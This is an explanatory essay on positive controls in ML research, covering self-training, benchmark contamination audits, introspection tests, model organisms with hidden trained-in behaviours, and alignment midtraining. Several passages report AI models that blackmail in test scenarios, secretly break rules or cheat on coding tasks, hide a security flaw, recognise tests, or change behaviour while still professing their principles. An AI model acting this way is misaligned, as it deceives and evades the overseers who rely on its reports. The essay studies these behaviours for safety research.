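In the study, three rounds of self-training improved results on rarely solved problems far less than distillation did. The data don't show whether distillation is better at making never-solved problems solvable. Across all seeds, distillation improved results on five of the ten never-solved problems and self-training on two, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 35% of the time. With self-training at two, distillation would have needed eight to pass the usual 5% threshold. On the ten rarely solved problems from AIME 2026, which took place after the model's training data ended, distillation improved results on six and self-training on two, which is also not a significant difference.

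"Never solved" only means not solved in the attempts made. After no successes in 1,408 tries, the true solve rate could still be about 0.2%.

Xu and colleagues describe their null result as a bound. If training raised the solve rate on a never-solved problem to 2.4%, the test would detect the change 80% of the time. It would miss a rise to 1% more than half the time, so self-training may have produced many small improvements that the test couldn't detect. The 2.4% figure also assumes that two successes are enough for a detection, which is true under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction only if the trained model improves on at least nine problems. Two of the three majority-voting seeds improved on only four, so detection required three successes and the bound for those seeds is about 3.3%.

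The paper also makes the stronger claim that no self-trained model gave more than one correct answer in 128 on any never-solved problem. Its own results contradict this, because the test detected improvement on two of these problems, one for majority voting and one for STaR. Both detections remain significant under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which requires at least three correct answers. The bound therefore applies only to the problems where the test found nothing, and it would be wrong to say that self-training never solved a new problem.

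All these results come from one model family and about 270 training steps, far fewer than the methods' developers use. The training problems were also much easier than AIME. STaR found a correct solution to more than 80% of them, and practice on problems a model can already solve is unlikely to teach it to solve the hardest ones.

Methods that seek out a model's failures may do better. In Schröder's experiment, the model wrote short programs and predicted what they would print. It then trained on the true output of programs that it had predicted wrongly at least once in four attempts. After three rounds, average accuracy on the fresh exam over four runs rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. This doesn't contradict *Phantom Gains*, because the correct answers came from running the programs, not from the model. The exam also took only one answer per question, so some of the gain could be sharpening.

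### A ten-point fall in refusals

Xu and colleagues also checked whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On a test with ten prompts, the refusal rate after STaR fell by ten points, or one prompt, and the rate had also moved up and down between rounds. The fall seemed to agree with earlier reports that self-training erodes safety, but when the test was repeated three times with 50 prompts, the falls were 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points.

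The longer test could also give misleading results. For majority voting, three repeats on the same saved models showed drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and the 11.5-point drop was statistically significant. The researchers sampled four answers to each prompt, and answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so the 200 answers were only as informative as about 70 to 110 independent ones.

They conclude that any change in safety from self-training is smaller than about 11 points, but don't claim that safety was unchanged. Even that conclusion is too strong, because 11 points is roughly the test's minimum detectable effect, not an upper limit on the change. The 95% interval from the significant repeat extends to a fall of 19.6 points. The other repeats make a fall that large unlikely, but a five-point fall would fit most of the results and could matter a great deal to a developer.

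## Test questions leaked into training on purpose

The distillation control made the self-training study's null result more informative. A positive control can also show that a null result means less than it seemed to, as Opoku and Banahene (2026) found with *CleanScore*. Their method looks for contamination, where a model saw a benchmark's questions during training and may score higher as a result.

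CleanScore compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on rewordings that no model has seen. Opoku and Banahene sampled 200 questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and 200 from ARC Challenge. A language model wrote two rewordings of each, keeping the facts and the answer. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the result for each question is:

wording advantage = score on the published question − average score on its two rewordings

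A model that has memorised the published questions should score higher on them, on average, than on reworded versions. But a rewording can also be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Opoku and Banahene therefore prepared 100 new questions, kept them private and measured the same difference in scores on those. They would report contamination only if the difference on the published questions was distinguishable from zero both on its own and after subtracting the difference on the private questions, with an extra allowance of two points.

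They audited five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The average advantage ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points across the ten pairings of model and benchmark, and none met the rule. The rule is a weak detector, mainly because 100 private questions are too few. In simulations, it flagged a ten-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. The 95% interval for the advantage is a better guide, since it excluded zero in at least 96% of those simulated audits. In the real audits, the interval's upper end was about 5 points or less for four pairings and 21 points for the least precise one.

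The original limit on answer length had cut off up to 41% of a model's GSM8K answers. A rerun of the audit with a longer limit also found no sign of contamination. But the larger Qwen model now answered 93.8% of the rewordings correctly, so its score on the original wording could be at most 6.2 points higher, however much it had memorised.

### A larger estimate with weaker evidence

Before the audit, Opoku and Banahene leaked test questions into the training of two very small models, SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, to see whether the method would detect the leaks. They trained 40 copies of each model, using ten seeds for each of four training sets: unrelated instructions, arithmetic practice, the same practice plus 60 test questions in their published wording, and the same practice plus rewordings of those 60 questions. The copies trained only on arithmetic practice served as sham-trained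 controls.

In SmolLM2, leaking the published questions raised the wording advantage by 2.0 points compared with practice alone, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4. In Qwen the rise was 4.3 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 10.4. Qwen's estimate is about twice as large but is weaker evidence of an effect, because it is smaller relative to its standard error. The intervals imply standard errors of 0.6 points for SmolLM2 and 2.7 for Qwen, which puts the estimates 3.2 and 1.6 standard errors from zero. With ten pairs of runs, the usual threshold for significance is 2.26.

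Qwen's results varied much more from seed to seed than SmolLM2's. Among the copies trained on unrelated instructions, the standard deviation was 6.1 points for Qwen and 1.6 for SmolLM2. Judging by the width of Qwen's interval, the audit would need more than 30 seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.3 points. An effect as large as SmolLM2's, or several times larger, would also fit the data, so the result doesn't show that the audit fails on Qwen.

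Even the clear result is hard to attribute to memory of particular questions. In SmolLM2, the advantage was slightly lower on the 60 leaked questions than on the 60 left out of training. Opoku and Banahene suggest that the model learned the whole set's published wording style from the leaked questions.

Leaking the rewordings produced no detectable advantage in either model. Opoku and Banahene count this as a correct result for the audit. But the copies trained on the rewordings had still seen the substance of the test, so we could equally count this as a leak that the audit failed to detect.

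### Gains that carry over to rewordings

A second set of experiments measured how much of a leak the audit misses. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples each, including 100 of the 200 audited GSM8K questions in their published wording. They used four seeds per model. Fine-tuning also changed the models' general ability at arithmetic, so they used the other 100 questions for comparison:

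effect of the leak = change on leaked questions − change on unleaked questions

For example, in the first Qwen run, the score rose from 46% to 61% on the leaked questions and fell from 49% to 40% on the unleaked ones, so the effect was 15 + 9 = 24 points. On rewordings, which the model had never seen, the same calculation gives 17.5 points. The audit measures only the difference between these two effects, 6.5 points.

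| Model | Effect on leaked wording | Effect on unseen rewordings | Visible to the audit | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | +46.0 | +36.1 | +9.9 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +24.3 | +15.4 | +8.9 | 63% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | +18.0 | +21.3 | −3.3 | 118% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +12.5 | +4.0 | +8.5 | 32% |
| Average effects | +25.2 | +19.2 | +6.0 | 76% |

On average, about three-quarters of the benefit carried over to the reworded questions, where the audit can't detect it. This is unsurprising, because a model that has learned how to solve a problem can use the same solution when only the names and wording change.

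The 95% interval for the hidden share runs from 50% to 113%. A share above 100% means the model gained more on the rewordings than on the text it trained on, as StableLM did. The audit would have found no sign of contamination in StableLM, although the leak raised its accuracy by 18 points. More seeds would barely narrow the interval, because every run used the same 200 questions. The share also varied too much between models for 76% to be a good estimate for another model.

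### What the null result still rules out

We can now conclude much less about contamination from the null result on the five audited models. If their leaks behaved like the planted ones, dividing the upper end of each interval by the share of the effect that the audit can detect gives a rough limit on the total effect. The table gives these limits for GSM8K, in points averaged over all the questions.

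| Audited model | Wording advantage | Upper end of interval | Limit on total effect if 50% is hidden | Limit if 76% is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.5 | 3.0 | 6 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | 4.2 | 8 | 18 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.8 | 5.3 | 11 | 22 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +1.5 | 6.0 | 12 | 25 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +4.5 | 10.3 | 21 | 43 |

The interval allows for the whole effect being hidden, in which case the audit sets no limit. The calculation also assumes that rewording alone doesn't make a question harder or easier.

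If every GSM8K question had leaked with the average effect of the planted leaks, the visible advantage would be about 6 points. The intervals for Phi-3-mini and the two Qwen models exclude that. If half had leaked, the advantage would be about 3 points, which none of the five intervals clearly excludes.

### A leak in a form the scorer ignored

Opoku and Banahene also leaked 100 ARC questions into StableLM, but their first attempt failed. Each training example ended with the letter of the correct option, whereas the scoring software checks which option's text the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without ever showing it a lettered list. Training made the model favour whichever option came first. Its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points, while its accuracy on the others rose by 4.

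The training loss had fallen from 1.01 to 0.16, so by that measure the model had learned its material well. Opoku and Banahene caught the problem because they had decided in advance that the leak must raise accuracy on the trained wording by at least 5 points relative to the unleaked questions. The run fell short, so they counted it as a failed manipulation and could not use it to judge whether ARC leaks carry over to rewordings.

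They then replaced the letter with the text of the right option, although their plan had ruled out further ARC runs. This time the leak raised accuracy by 49 points on the published wording and by 51 on the rewordings, so the audit would have shown a gap of −2 points. The ARC rewordings change the question but keep the options word for word, so a memorised answer still matches. Testing more questions would not help the audit detect this leak.

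When the options were also new, the leak still raised accuracy by about 20 points on average, ranging from 18 to 24 over four seeds. Only a language model had checked those rewordings.

### Building a stronger control

A positive control should include a leak about as small as those the test is meant to find. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, calibrated a similar audit on 74 Llama-2 models that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions. The standard leak of test questions produced a gap of 18.7 points, but a single pass through the questions produced a gap of only 6.2 points.

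Xiao and Cheng then found little sign of uneven contamination among 47 public models. They considered this null result informative because their audit could detect gaps of 3.4 to 5.0 points, but that range applies only to leaks that show up as a gap in the audit. The audit missed a leak of reworded test questions, for which it measured a gap of −9.1 points. Comparing the rewordings with newly written questions revealed the leak as a gap of 33.4 points. New questions are therefore a better comparison than rewordings, though they may differ more in difficulty.

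Several seeds are necessary even when the leak is large. OLMo's visible advantage in CleanScore ranged from 0.5 to 15 points over four seeds. A team that ran only one seed could have concluded either that the audit works well or that it doesn't work at all.

Unexposed questions show how the score would have changed without the leak, but only if the leak doesn't affect them too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained an Olmo 3 model on half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Subtracting one half's result from the other's, as CleanScore does, would have given an effect of about zero.

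A sham-trained model can reveal such spillover. Opoku and Banahene trained one for ARC with no test questions in its data, and its scores on the two halves of the test moved to within 2 points of each other. Its score on the unleaked half rose by 1 point, compared with 5 points in the matching run with a leak. The difference may be spillover, but with one run of each it could easily be noise. They ran no such control for GSM8K, so the effects in the table above could be underestimates.

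In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) paired every contaminated run with a clean run that used the same seed. Over five pairs, an apparent sign of contamination from leaking only the answers was drift that also appeared in the clean runs.

The control also has to go through the whole procedure, including the final decision. When Opoku and Banahene ran the complete audit on their first contaminated Qwen model, the average advantage moved only from −2.5 to +0.8 points, partly because half the questions had not leaked, and the decision rule did not flag contamination. The 24-point gain on the leaked wording, taken alone, would have made this look like a strong control.

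### A control that strengthened its null

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tests whether language models can report changes to their own internal activity. Ferrara used software to alter a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while the model processed a benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. In sham runs, Ferrara asked the same thing without altering anything. A model that always says yes would be right about every altered run, so Ferrara measured how well the answers separate altered runs from sham runs, using AUROC. This is the probability that a random altered run gets a higher score than a random sham run, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5.

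None of the eight ordinary models reliably separated altered runs from sham runs. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over guessing below 0.0015.

As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to report such changes, using 400 altered examples and 400 sham ones. When tested with new alterations, the model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Ferrara also trained simple classifiers on the activations of two ordinary models, and they recognised altered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. These results show that the alterations left a trace and that the scoring could register a correct report of it. In CleanScore, by contrast, the planted leak clearly changed the model, but the audit's measure hardly moved.

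The null result is narrow because all 11,216 pairs came from two models. The comparison across all eight models had only 508 pairs. About two-thirds of the 11,216 came from the ordinary Qwen model, which almost always answered that nothing had changed. A constant answer gives an AUROC of 0.5 with almost no spread, so much of the precision comes from that model's nearly constant answers.

Qwen's stated confidence was lower in altered runs than in sham runs, averaging 0.62 and 0.86 respectively, with an AUROC of 0.647. The null result therefore applies to the yes-or-no answers, and some information about the change still reached the model's output.

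The positive control also performed almost perfectly, so it doesn't show that the test would detect a weak ability. Ferrara trained it on one kind of alteration at one layer, whereas some of the other tests altered different layers and components. Ferrara notes that the control's success validates the test at that site but doesn't test introspection in the ordinary models.

### Whether a trained-in behaviour can vouch for a test

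Ferrara's control had learned what to answer from 800 examples. If a model developed the ability without such training, its reports might be rarer or vaguer, and the test might miss them. The same doubt applies to any positive control that researchers create by training. AI safety researchers call a model trained to show a chosen behaviour a model organism, and they use such models to check whether their auditing tools can find hidden behaviours.

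Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a realistic one:

- It shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- It keeps the original model's knowledge and conversational ability.
- On unrelated prompts, its written reasoning and internal activity resemble the original model's.

Wang and colleagues compared 11 earlier projects. All reported how often the behaviour appeared, but none fully measured conversational ability. They also tested 80 published models trained to follow hidden decision rules. These models kept 86% of the original model's conversation score but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning.

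By the second criterion, OLMo, one of CleanScore's contaminated models, is a poor stand-in for a natural case. In its first run, its score on the unleaked questions fell by 34 points. Much of its measured effect therefore came from this drop, which did not affect the leaked questions. A model trained on the test questions during ordinary pretraining would probably not have lost so much general ability.

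Two organisms can show a behaviour equally often and still not be interchangeable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to make 61 organisms with quirks such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still succeeded far more often on some organisms than on others. Organisms that learned the quirk during a realistic version of normal training were often harder for these tools to read than those fine-tuned on it afterwards.

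A tool that finds a fine-tuned quirk may therefore miss a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from 33 organisms and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. Wang and colleagues, however, found that mixing in chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. They prefer moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original model's. In one example, moving them a fifth of the way back left the behaviour about as frequent as before.

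An unrealistic organism isn't always easier to audit, though. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to show biases about patients. The auditing tools found more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a team can't correct for a poor control by assuming it makes the test look too good.

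Some evidence shows how natural leaks differ from planted ones. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and found equivalent versions of 76% of the problems in the CodeForces programming test and all of those in MBPP. Most were worded so differently that standard filters missed them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested planted leaks by inserting benchmark answers into pretraining data. The effect grew with the number of repetitions, and much of it faded as training continued.

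CleanScore's leaks were exact copies of test questions and came at the very end of training. Such leaks should be about the easiest for a wording-based audit to detect, yet the audit missed an estimated three-quarters of the effect. It would probably miss even more if the leaked questions were reworded. It may miss less if a question appeared word for word hundreds of times in pretraining, because the model's memory could then depend more on the exact text, but none of these studies measured how much an audit misses in that case.

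## Training on documents about aligned AI: a null result and how far its control reaches

Training documents can teach a model the answers to leaked test questions, and they might also teach it how to behave. Language models are trained on many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive or attack people. When a developer later tells a model that it is an AI assistant, it may act like the AI systems in those texts. Researchers call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment. If it is right, adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data should make models safer.

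In January 2026, one team reported that training small models on documents about aligned AI had a large effect. In March, a second team trained a more capable model on the same kind of documents and found little effect, except on tests that closely resembled the documents.

### A large effect in small models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own values. The score is the share of misaligned choices, so choosing at random would score 50%.

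The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts. For each of these questions, they had other language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents include news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extends to new situations.

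For some models, the documents made up about 1% of the text throughout training. Others were trained on them only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column gives this share for the same models after fine-tuning and preference training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Documents added | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
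|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |

A full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so Tice and colleagues used one seed per model. Their error bars show variation across eight versions of the prompt and don't include training noise.

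Even so, seed noise is unlikely to explain the effect of the aligned documents. The team trained three more models on aligned documents after filtering out most other text about AI, and these made misaligned choices on only 2 to 4% of the article questions. The six models aren't replicates, and some share a pretraining run, but seed noise would have had to lower the rate in nearly all of them. The effect also lasted through post-training, after which all six scored between 7 and 14%.

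The evidence on misaligned documents is less consistent. The model trained on them throughout went from 44.7% to 50.8%, about what random choice would give, and didn't change on the textbook questions. After post-training, it made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline, while the two models trained on the documents later made more. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Each model was trained only once, so an unusual run could also explain the reversal.

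The main tests were all multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents. The effects were weaker on tests less like the documents. Post-training removed most of the differences on a personality test, and the aligned documents didn't protect models from emergent misalignment. The team also tried fiction about kindly AI characters, set mostly outside high-stakes situations, but it worked much less well than the main documents. They think this may be mainly because the main documents were more similar to the test questions.

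### Three runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, took the experiment to a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers made three training runs from the same pretrained model:

- One read 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens.
- One read the same number of misaligned documents.
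- One skipped this stage.

All three then went through the same reasoning training, which consisted of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on tests of science and programming.

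The alignment tests came in three groups. The first was the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study. The second was seven chat tests, which included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The third was agentic tests, in which the model could secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks that have no honest solution.

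| Tests | Aligned against misaligned documents | Document runs against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Aligned run behaved better | Aligned run above, misaligned run below |
| Chat | Similar on five tests, and each run ahead on one | Both equal or better on all seven |
| Agentic | Mixed results | No significant difference on average |

The differences on the multiple-choice questions were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In the chat tests, the aligned run did better on blackmail, but the misaligned run did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being.

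OpenAI describes one run per arm and mentions no repeats. The researchers call the agentic averages "not significantly different" but don't say which sources of variation their comparison covers. It can't have covered training noise, because each arm was trained only once.

### The misaligned documents as a positive control

The researchers included the misaligned run to control for confounding factors. We can also read it as a positive control, though this goes beyond their analysis. Tice and colleagues had already found that training on documents about misaligned AI makes a model choose misaligned actions more often, especially when the documents come late in training, as they did for OpenAI's model.

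The control worked on the multiple-choice questions. The misaligned run scored below the baseline, so the test could detect a change in the direction the documents were meant to produce. A null result from the aligned documents would therefore have been informative on these questions.

On the chat and agentic tests, the misaligned documents didn't lower the scores as expected. This differs from a failed experiment in the clinical sense because nobody had established that misaligned documents affect these tests. The misaligned run is better described here as a second intervention with an unknown effect, so the experiment had no positive control for these tests.

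The control may not be reliable even on questions close to the documents. These questions describe the same situations as the documents, so a gap between the runs could come partly from the models remembering what they read. The textbook questions reduce this concern, but they have the same format and similar themes.

Some of the misaligned documents could also teach the opposite lesson. One of OpenAI's examples is a news feature about an AI monitor that stays silent about a security flaw. The article presents the silence as a safety problem and discusses what it means for future designs. A model trained on it could learn that AIs hide flaws, or that hiding them is wrong.

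### Why both kinds of document might help

Both document runs matched or beat the baseline on every chat test, with substantial gains on the blackmail test and the well-being benchmark. OpenAI's researchers suggest that reading about alignment made the subject more salient to the models, regardless of how the AIs in the documents behaved. They also say the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests.

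Any extra 340 million tokens of articles and stories might also have raised the scores, or the baseline run might have been unlucky. Even if the documents had no effect, the baseline would score lowest of the three runs on any one test a third of the time. If the seven tests were independent, it would score lowest on all of them only about once in 2,200 experiments. But the seven scores come from the same three models, and if a poor seed lowers all of a model's scores together, the probability is back to one in three.

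*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, a later study by O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), shows how much a missing control for document training can matter. The team, which included researchers from both earlier studies, wrote documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special mode, named with an invented token. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on the documents, then fine-tuned it to give risky advice while telling it that it was in the special mode. Finally, they tested it without mentioning the mode.

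Documents about unsafe behaviour lowered the misalignment rate by an average of 20.25 points on tests unrelated to the advice. Documents with harmless content lowered it by 13.33 points. In these, the special mode either made the AI bring every conversation round to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. Without these comparisons, the team would have credited the whole reduction to the descriptions of unsafe behaviour.

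The harmless documents weren't fully neutral, since they still taught the model that a special mode existed. They also failed to keep the misalignment contained when O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning. Still, with one more training run on unrelated documents, OpenAI could have tested whether training on extra documents of any kind raises chat scores.

### Five explanations for the null result

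The documents may affect behaviour only in situations close to those they describe. Consistent with this, the gap between the runs shrank from the article questions to the textbook questions and mostly vanished on the chat tests. The 6.9-billion-parameter models also showed weak results in situations further from the documents.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found limited generalisation in a more controlled setting. The team invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained models on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned them on examples of only five of its seven clauses. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model midtrained on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter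 Gemma model, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions.

Training on other documents has affected behavior much further from their subject. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of how the model should behave, and on stories about AIs that follow it. The rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A simpler experiment used only the stories, but its baseline had no document training, so it can't separate the effect of the stories' content from the effect of training on extra text.

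In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Limited generalisation is therefore a plausible account of the particular documents OpenAI used, but not of document training as a whole.

Reasoning training may instead have erased an initial effect. OpenAI's researchers write in their introduction that the effects near the documents tended to disappear during this training, although their results section describes a clear difference between the three runs. Baines and colleagues saw a similar loss. After ordinary fine-tuning, their charter-trained Gemma 4 model followed the charter 34 points more often than the control did. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points.

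A small amount of contrary training can change how a model acts. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of 8,192 fine-tuning examples to favour the cheapest crew, GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change. Most of their results come from one seed per condition, but a fall of 77 percentage points is far larger than the training noise in most of the studies above, and the pattern recurred across model sizes.

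Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents survived reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict the other results, because their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Training on mathematics and coding problems doesn't reinforce what the model learned from the documents in this way.

The 340 million tokens of documents may also have been too few, as OpenAI's researchers point out. The 6.9-billion-parameter models changed dramatically after 500 million tokens, which isn't much more, but a more capable model may need a larger amount. On the other hand, Kutasov and colleagues reduced misaligned behaviour on agentic tests with only 14 million tokens of stories.

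More documents don't always help. O'Brien and colleagues trained nine models on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens. Misalignment on tests unrelated to the risky advice was lowest at 300 million tokens, at 19%, and rose to 26% at 1.8 billion. They trained only one model on each amount, so the rise could be noise. No one has varied the amount for OpenAI's model, so this explanation remains possible, though the evidence for it is thin.

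The chat and agentic tests might be unable to detect what the documents changed. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, so most of those tests can detect some change, but it may be better reasoning rather than a change in what the model is inclined to do. There is better evidence that the blackmail scenario can detect the effect of documents, since they changed the results on a similar scenario at Anthropic. It is also the only chat test on which OpenAI's aligned run did better than its misaligned run.

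Reinforcement learning changed the agentic scores more than either set of documents did, so those tests can also detect some effects of training. But neither set of documents detectably changed the average agentic score, so the experiment doesn't show that the tests can detect the effects of training on documents. Anthropic's results show that tests of this general kind can detect the effects of training aimed at alignment. For instance, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it gives thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misaligned actions on three agentic tests fell from 22% to about 1%. However, those were different tests on a different model.

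Finally, with only one run per arm, chance can produce large differences. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, two single runs must differ by about 8 points to pass the usual threshold, and safety scores can vary more than that. Reinforcement learning may add to the noise. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning with several seeds, only one of their document sets kept misalignment low every time, while misalignment spread in at least one seed for each of the others. With one seed per arm, the conclusion about those other sets could have depended on which seed was used.

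Limited generalisation is best supported for the chat tests, where the two document runs were close on five of seven measures that do respond to training, though the tests could have missed a difference of a few points. For the agentic tests, the experiment can't show whether the result reflects limited generalisation, noise, or tests that can't detect what documents change. OpenAI's researchers present their findings as early negative results. The data support little more than their narrower statement that these documents did not meaningfully improve the alignment of this model.

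### An experiment that could decide

None of the later studies repeats OpenAI's comparison with the missing controls. A conclusive version would need at least six arms:

1. No extra documents.
2. Neutral documents of the same length and formats, written by the same language models but about people in ordinary jobs.
3. Documents about AI systems that never face a choice between aligned and misaligned actions.
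4. The aligned documents.
5. The misaligned documents.
6. A treatment already known to move the chat and agentic tests.

The arm trained on neutral documents is the sham-trained control. Comparing it with the third arm would show whether training on documents about AI has an effect, and comparing the third arm with the fourth and fifth would show whether the AI's choices in those documents matter. The team should also count how often each model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, because none of these arms rules out test awareness.

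Anthropic's constitution documents and stories are a good candidate for the positive control, since a model is trained on them in the same form and at the same stage as the other documents. The advice conversations had a stronger effect per token, but they are a different kind of training. Either treatment would have to produce a measurable change on the exact tests in the experiment, and that change would have to last through the same reasoning training. An effect that disappears during reinforcement learning can't show that the final tests can detect a change.

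The number of seeds needed depends on training noise, which nobody has measured for this experiment. O'Brien and colleagues provide a rough clue. They trained two models on separate samples of 300 million tokens from the same recipe, and the models differed by 5 points on risky advice and 2 points on the other tests. If the standard deviation is about 3 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes six runs per arm, or 36 runs for the six arms. If the standard deviation is 6 points, detecting the same difference takes 23 runs per arm. The team should use new seeds for both the document stage and the reinforcement learning, since either could be the main source of noise.

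The aligned and misaligned documents also need to be tested at several doses, such as 34 million, 340 million and 1 billion tokens, with neutral documents added to keep the total constant. A weaker dose of the positive control would show whether the tests can detect a small effect. Testing every model before and after the reasoning training would show when any difference disappeared.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
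|---|---|
| The documents don't generalise | The positive control moves the distant tests, but the aligned and misaligned arms match each other both before and after reasoning training |
| Later training erased the effect | The aligned and misaligned arms differ before reasoning training and converge during it |
| The dose was too small | The gap between the aligned and misaligned arms grows with the dose |
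| The tests can't register the effect | The positive control changes behaviour elsewhere but not on these tests |
| Noise hid the effect | The arms' averages differ, although many single runs overlap |
| Reading about AI is what matters | All three arms with documents about AI beat the neutral documents by similar amounts |

Several of these results could occur together. For example, the documents might have a small effect that reasoning training then halves. Starting all the arms from one pretrained model would save most of the cost, but the answer would then apply only to that model. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their method on a 120-billion-parameter model and found that it was not consistently effective on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, so a second starting model would be more useful than a few extra seeds on the first.
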